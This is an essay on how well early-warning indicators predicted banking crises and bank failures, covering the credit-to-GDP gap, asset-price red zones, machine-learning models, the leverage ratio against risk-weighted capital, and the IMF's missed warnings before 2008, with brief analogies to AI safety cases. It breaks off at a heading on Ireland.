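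A trend fitted to the whole history would use data from after the crisis, an error that Osband and Van Rijckeghem found in studies of Asia. Economists therefore refit the trend for each date using only earlier data, which they call a one-sided filter. This removes the hindsight but makes the latest reading unreliable, because it is too early to tell whether a recent rise in debt is a boom or a lasting change.

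In a hypothetical case, debt climbs from 100% to 140% of GDP in eight years. The one-sided trend rises with it to 122%, so the gap is 18 points. Debt then falls back to 115%. An economist who refits the trend ten years later might put it at 112% in the peak year, which makes the gap 28 points. A long boom therefore raises the one-sided trend and makes the gap look smaller at the time. After the bust, the one-sided trend stays high for years, so a new boom can begin while the gap is still negative.

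The choice of λ is also open to dispute. *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap* (Kauko and Tölö, 2019) used almost 150 years of data from 15 countries and found that the best value for predicting banking crises was much lower than the usual one. The 2008 crisis did not dominate this result. A lower λ lets the trend follow the data more closely, so the gap responds more to recent acceleration than to a slow build-up.

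Regulators also need time to act, and the credit gap often starts to widen three or four years before a crisis, which gives banks time to build up capital. Regulators now use the gap as a guide for one of their capital requirements. Drehmann and Juselius, in *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), judged indicators partly by whether they give a signal early enough and whether that signal is stable. They singled out the credit gap and the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments. But debt service records are short, and Beutel and colleagues left the ratio out of their tests because including it would have meant dropping about 400 of 1,801 observations and six crises.

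### Adding asset prices

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) credits a 2002 paper by Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe with starting much of the research on credit as an early warning. Borio and Lowe, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, thought that officials were wasting effort trying to determine whether a given rise in prices was a bubble. That question is extremely hard to answer, and a central bank that acts on its answer risks a political fight. Borio and Lowe instead asked which combinations of debt and prices had preceded crises.

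Their data covered 38 crises in 34 countries from 1960 to 1999. They calculated every gap from information available at the time. Because few countries had long records of house prices, they used share prices, measured two years earlier than credit.

| The alarm sounds when | Noise-to-signal ratio, one year ahead | Crises called | Noise-to-signal ratio, three years ahead | Crises called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
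| Credit grows more than 8% in a year, after inflation | 0.47 | 74% | 0.35 | 87% |
| The credit gap exceeds 4 points | 0.24 | 79% | 0.20 | 79% |
| Share prices are more than 40% above trend | 0.32 | 50% | 0.19 | 68% |
| The credit gap and share prices both pass those thresholds | 0.13 | 42% | 0.06 | 55% |

The credit gap predicted crises better than one-year credit growth did, which suggests accumulated debt matters more than a single year of fast growth. Requiring high share prices as well removed almost three-quarters of the false alarms at the one-year horizon, but it also halved the share of crises predicted. Several of the missed crises were in Latin America in the late 1970s and South-East Asia in the 1990s, where share prices were not booming. Adding a third condition, on investment, lowered the ratio only to 0.12 and reduced the share of crises predicted to 34%.

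These ratios overstate how well the alarms performed. Borio and Lowe counted an alarm as correct if it sounded at any time in the window before a crisis, or in the crisis year itself, when it is too late for precautions. Under that rule, an alarm that sounded at random in 5% of years would have a ratio of about 0.51 one year ahead and 0.27 three years ahead, although it carries no information. The combined alarm's ratio is about a quarter of the random alarm's at both horizons, so it does contain information, but most of its apparent improvement at three years comes from the counting method. Its ratio of 0.06 is not comparable with the 0.19 that Reinhart and colleagues reported for the real exchange rate, which they scored month by month.

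### The chance of a crisis after a boom

Borio and Lowe chose their thresholds after seeing the crises, but all their data predated 2000, so the next decade tested the idea on new data. Greenwood and colleagues describe what followed, using data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016. They count a banking crisis when bank shares fall by more than 30% and bank failures are widespread, or when panicked creditors withdraw short-term funding from banks.

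Greenwood and colleagues first tested how well credit growth alone predicts crises. Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor had estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in a year's credit growth raises the chance of a crisis over the next five years by 2.8 percentage points, and Greenwood and colleagues got nearly the same figure from their own sample. In a similar regression, three-year growth in private debt explained only 2.5% of the variation in whether a crisis followed within three years. These results would support the view of Paulson, Geithner and Bernanke that crises are hard to predict.

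But a straight-line estimate averages the large booms with many ordinary years. When Greenwood and colleagues sorted the years by both debt growth and price growth, the largest booms stood out. The table pairs business debt with share prices and household debt with house prices, with all growth measured over three years.

| Debt growth | Asset price growth | Crisis within three years, business | Crisis within three years, household |
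|---|---|---|---|
| Middle fifth | Middle third | 8% | 3% |
| Highest fifth | Lowest third | 19% | 28% |
| Highest fifth | Middle third | 19% | 13% |
| Highest fifth | Highest third | 45% | 37% |

They call the bottom row the red zone. For businesses, this means debt has risen by more than 9% of GDP in three years and share prices have risen by more than about 30% after inflation. For households, the thresholds are a rise in debt of 7.6% of GDP and a rise in house prices of about 14%. When neither debt nor prices have grown unusually fast, the chance of a crisis within three years is about 7%. The pattern is less clear for households than for businesses, because rapid household borrowing was also dangerous when house prices were weak. Some of those years may have come late in a boom, after prices had started to fall.

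The same data show what a government gives up by making the alarm stricter. The looser "yellow zone" requires only debt growth in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds.

| Alarm | Country-years flagged | Followed by a crisis within three years | Crises preceded by an alarm | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 75 | 45% | 40% | 0.27 |
| Household red zone | 114 | 37% | 48% | 0.33 |
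| Either red zone | 170 | 36% | 64% | 0.33 |
| Both red zones | 19 | 79% | 16% | 0.18 |
| Either yellow zone | 515 | 20% | 82% | 0.72 |

The ratios are calculated from the error rates that Greenwood and colleagues report. The three-year window is the same for crisis and non-crisis years, so a random alarm would score about 1. Even the yellow zone missed nine crises, seven of which came soon after an earlier crisis, when credit was unlikely to be booming.

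A ROC curve plots, for every threshold, the share of crises an indicator flags against the share of calm periods it flags by mistake. The area under the curve is the chance that a random pre-crisis period has a worse reading than a random calm one, so a useless indicator scores 50% and a perfect one 100%. The areas range from 74% for business credit to 77% for the two sectors combined. These figures slightly overstate the indicators' accuracy, because Greenwood and colleagues drew each curve using the best pairs of thresholds they could find after the fact.

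Before the 2008 crisis, the United States was in the household red zone every year from 2002 to 2006. From 2005 to 2007, Spain was in both red zones and Denmark was in the business zone. Germany had no boom of its own, but by 2007 about a third of the countries were in each zone. When Greenwood and colleagues added those worldwide shares to their regression, the estimated chance of a German crisis within three years was 37%, and one began in 2008. For the United States, the estimate rose from 31% in 2002 to 51% in 2006.

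The American alarms of 2002 and 2003 count as false because the crisis began more than three years later, in 2007. By 2006 an official could have pointed out that the household alarm had been sounding for four years without a crisis. Greenwood and colleagues find that the statistical evidence for the household alarm weakened just before 2008, because there had been more false alarms but no new crises. When a danger builds slowly, a good indicator can therefore look least reliable shortly before the crisis it warned of.

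The authors also checked how much their results depended on hindsight. When they calculated thresholds only from data available at the time, the extra chance of a crisis in the red zone fell from 38 to 34 percentage points for businesses and from 30 to 24 for households. Ending the sample in 2000 hardly changed the business result and strengthened the household one, though using the lower pre-2000 thresholds weakened the findings somewhat. In developing countries, the household red zone had almost no predictive value, but that sample covered only 106 country-years.

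For a government deciding whether to act, the business alarm is far more useful than the currency index that Berg and Pattillo tested. A crisis followed 45% of the years with an alarm and about 10% of the years without one (the second figure is calculated from the published table). Under the break-even rule, the alarm changes the decision when the loss averted is between 2.2 and 10 times the cost of acting. For the currency index, the range was only 2.7 to 4.2.

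Greenwood and colleagues go further and argue that doing nothing in a boom is almost impossible to defend. They put the cost of a crisis at 150% of a year's GDP, because output usually does not return to its old path. In their example, sharply raising banks' capital requirements would cut that loss by 30%, saving 45% of GDP, but would cost 2% of GDP if no crisis was coming. They conclude that the government should act once the chance of a crisis within three years passes 31%.

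The 31% is the average chance of a crisis across all the years that Greenwood and colleagues' best alarm would flag, not the chance at which acting becomes worthwhile. By the break-even rule, spending 2% of GDP to save 45% is worthwhile when the chance of a crisis is above about 4%. If one round of tightening protects a country for three years, the 7% chance in normal times is enough to justify it, and the government needs no alarm. The alarm matters only if precautions work less well. If tightening cut the loss by 5% instead of 30%, it would save 7.5% of GDP and the break-even chance would be 27%, between the chances in normal times and in the red zone. Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorous estimates of how much such measures help. They observe that growth was about normal after false alarms, but this shows only that those booms ended without much damage. It doesn't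 measure the cost of a false alarm, which is the growth a government would have lost by acting on it.

### Which countries 2008 hit hardest

The least encouraging evidence comes from Rose and Spiegel (2009). In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, they tried to explain why the crisis hurt some of 107 countries more than others. This should have been easier than forecasting, because they already knew that a crisis had occurred.

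No single statistic measures how badly a country suffered, so they treated severity as a hidden quantity with four visible symptoms: changes during 2008 in output, share prices, the exchange rate and the country's credit rating. Their model has two parts, which they estimated together:

symptom = β × severity + error

severity = γ₁ × cause₁ + γ₂ × cause₂ + … + error

The first equation estimates severity from what the four symptoms have in common. The second tests whether conditions in 2006 or earlier explain that severity. Rose and Spiegel tried more than sixty possible causes, including domestic credit, house prices, bank regulation, foreign debt and reserves. Only the size of the earlier rise in share prices was a robust predictor, even though most accounts of the crisis featured house prices and the quality of regulation.

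They offer three possible reasons. The causes may have differed from country to country, although that makes it hard to explain why so many crises happened at once. A worldwide shock may have affected countries in ways unrelated to their own condition. Or the crisis may have started in one country, probably the United States, and spread through links that the model leaves out. They argue that a statistical warning system is unlikely to work well in any of these cases.

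Frankel and Saravelos (2011), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, reached a different result. To limit hindsight bias, they chose their indicators from a review of 83 studies, nearly all from before the crisis. Foreign reserves had been a significant predictor in 50 of those studies, the real exchange rate in 48 and credit growth in 22. They then tested whether these indicators' values from 2007 or earlier predicted which countries suffered in the crisis.

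Reserves predicted harm in simple regressions of five measures of harm on five measures of reserves. More than half of the results were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one in 20. An overvalued currency predicted a fall in the exchange rate but not the other kinds of harm. Countries where credit had grown fastest over the previous five years had significantly larger falls in share prices and GDP, though not in their currencies.

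Frankel and Saravelos think the disagreement comes mainly from the choice of dates. Rose and Spiegel measured harm over the calendar year 2008, but the worst of the crisis began in September and lasted into 2009. Frankel and Saravelos measured currencies and share prices from 15 September 2008, when the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, to 9 March 2009, when world share prices reached their low. They measured output from the second quarter of 2008 to the second quarter of 2009.

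The explanation is plausible, since annual figures mix months of growth with months of collapse, but it is probably incomplete. *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (Rose and Spiegel, 2011) added data for 2009 and still found few clear, reliable indicators, although countries with current account surpluses seemed better protected from the slowdown. Severity is also hard to measure. Their method ranked Japan as relatively unaffected despite a severe fall in output, partly because the yen rose.

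Neither result contradicts the evidence on credit booms. Greenwood and colleagues ask whether a banking crisis will begin in a given country within three years, and their data include decades in which most countries had none. The two studies of 2008 compare how badly countries were damaged once the crisis had begun. Frankel and Saravelos say they are studying the victims of contagion, not its source. Domestic credit growth is better evidence of whether a country will start a crisis than of whether it will escape one from abroad, as the German case illustrates.

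### Simple models against machine learning

A more flexible method should be able to predict crises better than a threshold on two growth rates, which leaves out most of what economists know about a country. Beutel and colleagues tested this on data from 15 advanced economies from 1970 to 2016, which included 22 banking crises. Each model used up to ten variables, including credit, house prices, share prices and the current account, to predict whether a crisis would start 5 to 12 quarters later.

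The simple model was a logit regression, which is closely related to the probit models used for currency crises. The other four models used machine-learning methods. One of them, k-nearest neighbours, finds the most similar quarters in the data and counts how many preceded a crisis. Another, the random forest, averages the predictions of many decision trees. The models were scored on "relative usefulness", which is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one no better than always or never issuing a warning. Bespalova recommends maximising the gap between the two alarm rates, which equals relative usefulness when misses and false alarms count equally.

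The machine learning methods scored much higher than the logit on the data used to build the models. With all ten variables, the random forest scored 0.99 and nearest neighbours 0.96, against 0.51 for the logit.

The researchers then had each model forecast the period from mid-2005 to 2016 one quarter at a time, using only what an analyst would have known at the time. For example, a model forecasting early 2006 could generally be trained only on data up to early 2003, because nobody yet knew whether later quarters were pre-crisis ones. The logit beat all four machine-learning methods, which often did worse than simply always or never issuing a warning. It would have predicted the crisis of 2007 and 2008 in many of the countries. The ranking held when Beutel and colleagues changed the crisis dates and the scoring. It also held when they replaced trend gaps with growth rates, so it does not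 depend on the disputed filter.

The likely reason is overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its examples along with the general pattern. The 171 pre-crisis quarters in the data come from only 22 crises, and neighbouring quarters of the same boom are nearly identical. A flexible method can score almost perfectly by recognising individual booms, but this does not help with the next one. The logit has too few parameters to memorise individual booms.

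Markus Holopainen and Peter Sarlin compared several methods on data they had not used for fitting and argued that machine learning improves on the logit, but Beutel and colleagues note that Holopainen and Sarlin's sample contained relatively few crises. Results also depend on how the models are tested. In cross-validation, researchers repeatedly hide part of the data and predict it from the rest. This test is too easy if a hidden quarter belongs to a boom whose other quarters remain visible. Using cross-validation both to tune a model and to grade it can also seriously overstate its accuracy, so Beutel and colleagues used it only for tuning.

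Their test covers only nine crises, most of them part of one global event, and excludes crises of purely foreign origin, which no model based on domestic data could be expected to foresee. The result supports simple models where crises are few, but it does not show that machine learning would still do worse with many more examples.

*AI Could Predict the Next Financial Crisis* (Gilson, 2026) describes a 2026 project in which the economists Antonio Coppola and Christopher Clayton trained a deep-learning model on 14 years of data about what investors held. The data ended in 2019, and the model accurately predicted how investors traded in the crash of 2020. It had many more examples to learn from than a short list of national crises, but it predicted how investors would trade in a crash, not whether one was coming. Coppola also warned that investors who know what data the model uses may move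 their risks to where regulators cannot see them. A published threshold for credit growth could similarly push lending to firms that the statistics do not cover.

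## Bank capital: the plain leverage ratio against banks' own risk models

Outside economists calculated the indicators in the studies of currencies and credit, but large banks help measure their own safety. Under international rules agreed in 2004, they can use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and regulators base the amount of capital they must hold partly on those estimates. A bank knows its borrowers better than any regulator does, but it also saves money when its risk estimates are low. Similarly, a frontier developer that writes the safety argument for a model it wants to release knows the model better than outsiders do, but has an incentive to understate the risks.

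### Two measures of one bank

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners, through share sales and retained profits. It absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Regulators compare it with the bank's assets in two ways:

leverage ratio = capital / total assets

risk-weighted ratio = capital / Σ (asset × risk weight)

The leverage ratio counts every dollar of assets equally, while the risk-weighted ratio counts a safe asset at a fraction of its value. The table compares two invented banks, with amounts in billions of dollars and each bank's own risk weights in brackets.

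| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 300 (0%) | 100 (0%) |
| Mortgages | 500 (10%) | 300 (20%) |
| Business loans | 200 (60%) | 600 (90%) |
| Total assets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk-weighted assets | 170 | 600 |
| Capital | 25 | 60 |
| **Leverage ratio** | 2.5% | 6.0% |
| **Risk-weighted ratio, own weights** | 14.7% | 10.0% |
| **Risk-weighted ratio, fixed weights** | 5.6% | 8.0% |

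Bank A looks weak on the leverage ratio and strong on the risk-weighted one. The last row uses fixed weights of 0%, 50% and 100%, like those in Basel I (1988), the first international agreement on bank capital. With those weights Bank A is again the weaker bank, so its lead on the risk-weighted ratio depends entirely on the weights its own staff calculated.

Either measure could better predict which bank fails. If mortgages lose 4% of their value and business loans lose 5%, Bank A loses $30 billion and fails, while Bank B loses $42 billion and survives. But if business loans lose 11% and mortgages lose nothing, Bank A loses $22 billion and survives, while Bank B loses $66 billion and fails.

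Basel I ran to 30 pages, and its weights were crude. Every mortgage had the same weight, so banks had a reason to keep the riskiest ones, which paid the most interest. Basel II, the 2004 revision, tried to fix this by tying capital more closely to risk. A bank that used its own models sorted its borrowers into grades and estimated the chance that a borrower in each grade would default within a year. A fixed formula then turned that chance into a capital requirement:

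capital = L × [N((G(p) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − p] × maturity adjustment

Here p is the bank's estimate of the chance of default, L is the share of the loan lost in a default, and R measures how much borrowers tend to default together. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. The N term is the default rate in a year bad enough that it should occur once in a thousand years.

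Suppose a business loan has two and a half years to run, and the bank would lose 45% of it in a default. If the bank estimates the chance of default at 1%, the formula gives a default rate of 14% in the very bad year and a capital requirement of $7.39 for every $100 lent. If the bank estimates the chance at 0.25%, the requirement falls to $3.96. Basel I would have required $8 in both cases. Regulators had to approve the models, but they wanted banks to adopt them and designed the rules so that banks that did would usually have a lower requirement.

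### Which measure picked out the banks that failed

In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Haldane and Madouros of the Bank of England compared the leverage ratios and risk-weighted capital ratios of about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. The 37 banks that later failed or needed a government rescue had leverage ratios that were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a difference significant at the 1% level. The risk-weighted ratios of the two groups did not differ significantly.

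In their regression, each extra percentage point on the leverage ratio was associated with about 31% lower odds of failure. An extra point on the risk-weighted ratio was associated with 15% lower odds, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. With both ratios in the regression, the figures were 30% for the leverage ratio and 7% for the risk-weighted ratio.

Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, extended the comparison to 116 banks in 25 countries. Of these banks, 42 failed between 2007 and 2009. For each of eleven indicators, they set the threshold by Bespalova's rule, which here means choosing the threshold that gives the largest gap between the share of failing banks flagged and the share of surviving banks flagged.

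| Indicator at the end of 2006 | Median, failed banks | Median, surviving banks | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 3.46% | 4.69% | 39 |
| Borrowing from financial markets | $264bn | $122bn | 40 |
| Loans relative to deposits | 1.69 | 1.19 | 34 |
| Basel I risk-weighted ratio | 7.89% | 8.34% | 22 |
| Net stable funding ratio | 0.91 | 0.92 | 14 |

The last indicator measures whether a bank has enough dependable funding for the assets it could not sell quickly. It weights each type of asset and funding separately, and it did much worse than the simple ratio of loans to deposits.

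The best threshold for the leverage ratio was 4.15%. It flagged 74% of the banks that failed and 35% of those that survived, a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.47. About 54% of the flagged banks failed, against 19% of the others. Under the break-even rule, the alarm changes the decision when the loss averted is between about 1.8 and 5.4 times the cost of acting. That range is wider than the currency index's but narrower than the business credit alarm's. Aikman and colleagues chose the threshold after the crisis, so a regulator choosing one in 2006 would probably have done worse.

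These results are limited evidence about banks' own models, because the risk-weighted ratios for 2006 still followed Basel I. Regulators set the weights on loans under Basel I, although banks had been allowed to use their own models for traded assets since 1996. The leverage ratio therefore outperformed a fairly simple system of risk weights. As Aikman and colleagues acknowledge, data from 2006 cannot show how the more elaborate weights of Basel II would have performed.

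Investors also seem to have relied more on the leverage ratio. Demirguc-Kunt, Detragiache and Merrouche (2013), in *Bank Capital*, used share prices instead of failures to judge how well banks withstood the crisis. Demirguc-Kunt and colleagues presented figures in 2011 for 381 banks in 12 countries. At large banks during the crisis, an extra percentage point of high-quality capital relative to total assets was associated with a quarterly stock return 0.54 points higher. When capital was measured relative to risk-weighted assets, the difference was 0.17 points and not statistically significant. Neither ratio had a significant effect before the crisis, or at small banks at any time. Demirguc-Kunt suggested in the World Bank's *Bank Capital Regulations* that investors thought banks could manipulate the risk weights, or at least thought the weights did not reflect the true risk.

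The consultancy McKinsey's *A better way to measure bank risk* found that the best predictor of distress in 2007–09 was a risk-weighted ratio with a strict definition of capital, counting only tangible common equity. Haldane and Madouros also tried a stricter definition on 45 of their banks, but the leverage ratio still explained far more than the risk-weighted one. The two analyses used different banks and definitions, either of which may explain the disagreement.

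The leverage ratio also missed some prominent failures. Wachovia, a large American bank, had a ratio of 5.6%, comfortably above the threshold, but it held many subprime mortgages. The Swiss bank UBS, which later needed a rescue, had a ratio of only 1.7%, but its market value looked ample against its risk-weighted assets. A regression that averaged the two measures might have given a weaker warning about UBS than the leverage ratio alone.

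### The same loans in different models

Supervisors have tested banks' models directly by giving several banks the same assets to assess. The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) describes an exercise in which 15 international banks calculated the risk of one hypothetical portfolio of traded assets. The committee, which brings together bank supervisors from many countries, found a substantial difference between the lowest and highest results. About a quarter of the variation came from extra multipliers that supervisors had imposed on particular banks. In a second exercise, the committee found that results usually varied more when positions were more complex.

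For loans, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) compared 32 banks' risk estimates for the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky they were. A bank with a typical risk-weighted ratio of 10% could have reported between 8% and 12% if it had used the most extreme banks' estimates, although most banks fell within a narrower range. The committee also examined the actual portfolios of more than 100 banks and found that most of the variation in their average risk weights came from differences in the assets they held.

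The banks' models ranked borrowers well, but a capital requirement depends on the absolute level of risk, and the banks had few defaults among these borrowers to estimate it from. AI developers may face a similar problem, since experts could agree that one AI model is more dangerous than another and still disagree about whether either is safe enough to release.

A comparison between banks cannot reveal an error that they all share. The European Central Bank (ECB) looked for such errors by inspecting the banks' models. The ECB (2021) reported more than 5,000 findings for banks to correct, and its review raised risk-weighted assets under the inspected models by 12%, or about €275 billion. If those models had covered all of a bank's assets, a reported capital ratio of 10% would have fallen to 8.9%. One cause, according to Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021), was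 that banks had underestimated how much they would lose when borrowers defaulted. The total does not show how much of the shortfall was deliberate, but the shortfall saved the banks money.

Banks' models seem to agree more than they used to. The law firm A&O Shearman's *EBA 2024 reports* (2025) summarises an exercise with 43 European banks in which most results for traded assets were fairly close. This makes the banks easier to compare, but it does not show that their estimates are right.

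### Why a crude rule can win

Beutel and colleagues' machine-learning models failed on new banking crises because they had learned the quirks of old ones. Statisticians describe the general problem by splitting a forecast's average error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the method is off on average. Variance is how much its answer changes with the data it happens to get, and noise is the part of the error nobody can predict. A crude rule usually has more bias and less variance than a flexible model.

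Suppose 4% of a certain kind of loan default in an average year, but the regulator's fixed rule assumes 6%. The rule has a bias of 2 points and no variance, so its squared error is 4. A bank instead uses the average of its last five years, which is right on average but typically misses by 3 points because a few years are much worse than the rest. Its squared error is 9. With 20 years of data, the typical miss halves to 1.5 points and the squared error falls to 2.25. The bank's method becomes more accurate than the rule at about 11 years of data. In reality, bad years come in clusters, so the bank would need more data than that.

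Aikman and colleagues ran a more realistic version of this test. They simulated 100 long histories of loan losses from corporate bond default rates between 1920 and 2011, and measured how often losses would exceed the required capital. The formula for banks' own models is designed for this to happen in one year in a thousand. When a simulated bank estimated default rates from the previous five years, the minimum Basel II allowed, losses exceeded capital in about one year in a hundred, whereas they never did under the simpler rules.

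The simulated bank did not manipulate its risk estimates. They fell during quiet years as the last wave of defaults dropped out of the data, so the bank had too little capital when the next wave came. The simpler rules had an advantage because they required more capital overall, but a version with fixed weights still did better than the models after the researchers scaled it to require the same average amount. The models did clearly better for the riskiest loans, with losses exceeding capital in 6% of years, compared with 30% under Basel I, though they required two to three times as much capital.

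Haldane and Madouros found the same effect of scarce data among about 8,500 American banks, of which 442 failed. They fitted a model with five standard indicators of a bank's health to random samples and used it to predict failures among other banks. With samples of 100 banks, which would contain about five failures, the model did worse than each of its indicators alone, and even worse than assigning every bank the average failure rate. With 1,000 banks, it did better than the average rate but still worse than a single measure of liquid assets.

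Simple methods do not always do better than complex ones. When Aikman and colleagues compared a short decision tree with a regression on the same indicators, the regression did better with four indicators and the tree did better with three. But a detailed calculation of catastrophic AI risk is very prone to error because there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. A simple threshold avoids some of this error, though developers still have to decide where to set it.

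### How banks can game each measure

The main objection to the leverage ratio is that it encourages banks to take more risk. A bank that just meets a leverage rule can swap $100 billion of government bonds for business loans without raising more capital. The loans pay more interest, so the bank has a reason to make the swap. Under the Basel I weights, the same swap would require another $8 billion of capital. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that an indicator becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manage it.

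Some evidence suggests that this happened in the United States, where banks already faced a leverage rule before the crisis. Among the 8,500 American banks, a low risk-weighted ratio significantly predicted failure, but a low leverage ratio did not. When Haldane and Madouros put both ratios in one regression, a higher leverage ratio went with more failures. Dividing the leverage ratio by the risk-weighted ratio gives the bank's average risk weight, so if two banks have the same risk-weighted ratio, the one with the higher leverage ratio must hold assets with a higher average risk weight. The result suggests that the risk weights contained useful information about these banks.

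Haldane and Madouros offer another explanation, that risk weights work better for small banks with simple assets. But Aikman and colleagues found that the leverage ratio also did relatively badly among the large American banks in their sample, which favours the explanation based on the leverage rule. Neither finding shows that banks changed their assets because of the rule, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

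A leverage rule also constrains the safest lenders most. Under a 3% leverage minimum, a lender needs $3 of capital for every $100 of mortgages. If the risk weight on those mortgages is 10%, a risk-weighted minimum of 6% requires only 60 cents. The Building Societies Association, which represents British mutual lenders, argued that the leverage ratio should be a cross-check on risk-weighted capital, not a parallel set of requirements.

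Banks can game risk weights too, by choosing the data or assumptions that make their assets look safest. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, changed an assumption in its own interest-rate model before it failed in 2023. Complicated rules give banks more such choices and make those choices harder for supervisors to spot. Haldane and Madouros estimate that a large bank's models could contain several million parameters once its traded assets are included.

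Using both ratios makes them harder to game. If Bank A halves the risk weight on its mortgages to 5%, its risk-weighted ratio rises from 14.7% to 17.2%, but its leverage ratio stays at 2.5%. If Bank B replaces its government bonds with business loans, its leverage ratio stays at 6%, but its risk-weighted ratio falls from 10% to 8.7%.

### The Basel III compromise

Regulators adopted this approach after the crisis in Basel III, which kept the banks' models but added a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. Gambacorta and Karmakar, in *Leverage and Risk-Weighted Capital Requirements*, describe the minimum as a response to limits the crisis had exposed in risk-sensitive ratios. American law already went further, as it had a leverage rule and required regulators to step in when capital fell too low.

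The 3% minimum is well below the level at which the leverage ratio worked best as a warning. The median failed bank in Aikman and colleagues' sample had a ratio of 3.46% and would have met the minimum, although Basel III defines both capital and exposures more strictly. Haldane and Madouros calculated that the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to guard against failure in the crisis.

The final version of Basel III, agreed in 2017, also limits how much a bank can gain from its own models. Its output floor works as follows:

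risk-weighted assets = the larger of (own models' total) and (72.5% of the standard total)

If the fixed weights in the earlier table were the standard ones, Bank A's standard total would be $450 billion. The floor would raise its risk-weighted assets from $170 billion to $326 billion and cut its ratio from 14.7% to 7.7%. Bank B's own total of $600 billion is already above its floor of $544 billion, so its ratio would not change. Aikman and colleagues ran simulations that support the general idea of a floor. When they stopped the estimated default rate for each grade of loan from falling below half its historical average, losses no longer exceeded capital except on the riskiest loans, and the models generally required less capital than the simpler rules.

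Trapanese, in *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk*, regards the final agreement as a step back towards simplicity, but countries have been slow to adopt it. The European Union began applying the floor in 2025 at 50% of the standard total and raised it to 55% in 2026. It is due to reach 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, Bank A could still report a ratio of 10.1%. Britain postponed its version until January 2027, and the United States had not adopted a final rule by the end of 2025. Grant Thornton's *The tower of Basel III* finds that national rules now differ materially from the agreed standard and from one another. The EU also gave banks temporary relief from parts of the floor. Making that relief permanent would give banks the biggest cut by 2033 among the reform options that Risk.net summarises alongside *EU stress tests*.

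## How warnings were explained away: reviews of the IMF, Ireland and Silicon Valley Bank

The studies of debt, asset prices and bank capital show how often a warning was right, but not what the people who saw it were thinking. Official reviews show some of this, because reviewers can read internal papers and question staff. Three of them describe the arguments that officials and bankers made against warnings about American mortgages, Irish house prices and interest-rate risk at Silicon Valley Bank.

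### The IMF and American mortgages

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its member countries' economies and is supposed to warn them of danger. In *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis*, Lamdany, Wagner and colleagues (2011) of the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found that the Fund gave few clear warnings from 2004 to 2007. In April 2007 it was still forecasting strong growth and thought that the risks to the world economy had declined.

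The IMF's staff already had figures on credit growth, leverage and household debt. They could also see that a growing share of American home buyers were taking out loans on which they paid only the interest, or less than the interest, so that the debt grew. In April 2006, three months before US house prices peaked, the Fund's two main publications discussed these loans and concluded that a housing slowdown would probably do little damage to the financial system. Their reasons were that few people had defaulted on mortgages in the past and that lenders had securitised many of the loans, pooling them and selling investors the right to the repayments. Any losses would therefore fall on many investors instead of a few banks.

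Other IMF experts questioned both reasons that same year in a background paper for talks between the largest economies. They wrote that the new kinds of mortgage had only a short history of defaults, so the reassuring record came mostly from other kinds of loan. They added that banks in several countries had bought securities backed by American mortgages, and that the ultimate effects of transferring the risk were largely unknown. Nobody followed up on the paper, and the Fund also did not change its work after Raghuram Rajan, then its chief economist, warned in August 2005 that a loss of confidence could freeze lending between banks.

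By 2007, IMF staff were using the argument to explain away new evidence against it. When defaults rose on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit), staff said the damage had spread little because risk was widely dispersed. They also took comfort from the high profits and capital of American banks. A senior IMF official later told the evaluators that those profits were a warning sign the Fund had missed. At the time, the Fund was telling Germany and Canada that their banks earned too little compared with American ones.

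In 2001 the Fund launched a systematic warning tool, the Vulnerability Exercise, but used it only on emerging markets. Using data from September 2007, the exercise rated every emerging market that later asked for an IMF programme as medium or high vulnerability. Some senior staff and Board members had suggested in 2003 and 2004 extending it to advanced economies. Others told the evaluators that informing those governments would have been uncomfortable. In 2009 the staff built a version for advanced economies and found that, with data available in 2006, it would have rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risk. This is weak evidence, because its designers knew which countries had been in trouble.

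The IMF Independent Evaluation Office put much of the blame on groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to reason within shared assumptions without challenging them. Most of the staff were macroeconomists who believed markets would discipline banks and advanced economies were unlikely to have a crisis. The evaluators also found "intellectual capture", meaning that staff were too impressed by the expertise of the large central banks they were supposed to assess. Some staff kept doubts to themselves. Several senior people felt that strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", although staff working on the United States reported no overt pressure to change their message.

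IMF staff (2011) replied that groupthink is "as much a description as an explanation". They argued that they had considered the contrary views but misjudged them against a much larger body of mainstream evidence. Most financial experts outside the Fund had made the same mistake. The objection is reasonable because a group that agrees for good reasons can look much like one that agrees out of habit, until events prove it wrong.

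Their other defence was that they lacked data on whether securitisation was dispersing risk or concentrating it. That may excuse them for not predicting the crisis, but it undermines their 2006 argument that risk had spread, because nobody had grounds for saying so without that data.

The IMF did better elsewhere, which groupthink also fails to explain. In 2007 its staff raised concerns about the high leverage of the two largest Swiss banks, and they repeatedly warned some emerging markets about credit booms, even where data were scarce. Deference explains more of this pattern, because the staff were most reluctant to challenge powerful governments that employed many economists of their own. Experience may be another reason, since the crises of the 1990s had taught the Fund to look for trouble in emerging markets.

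### Ireland's soft landing

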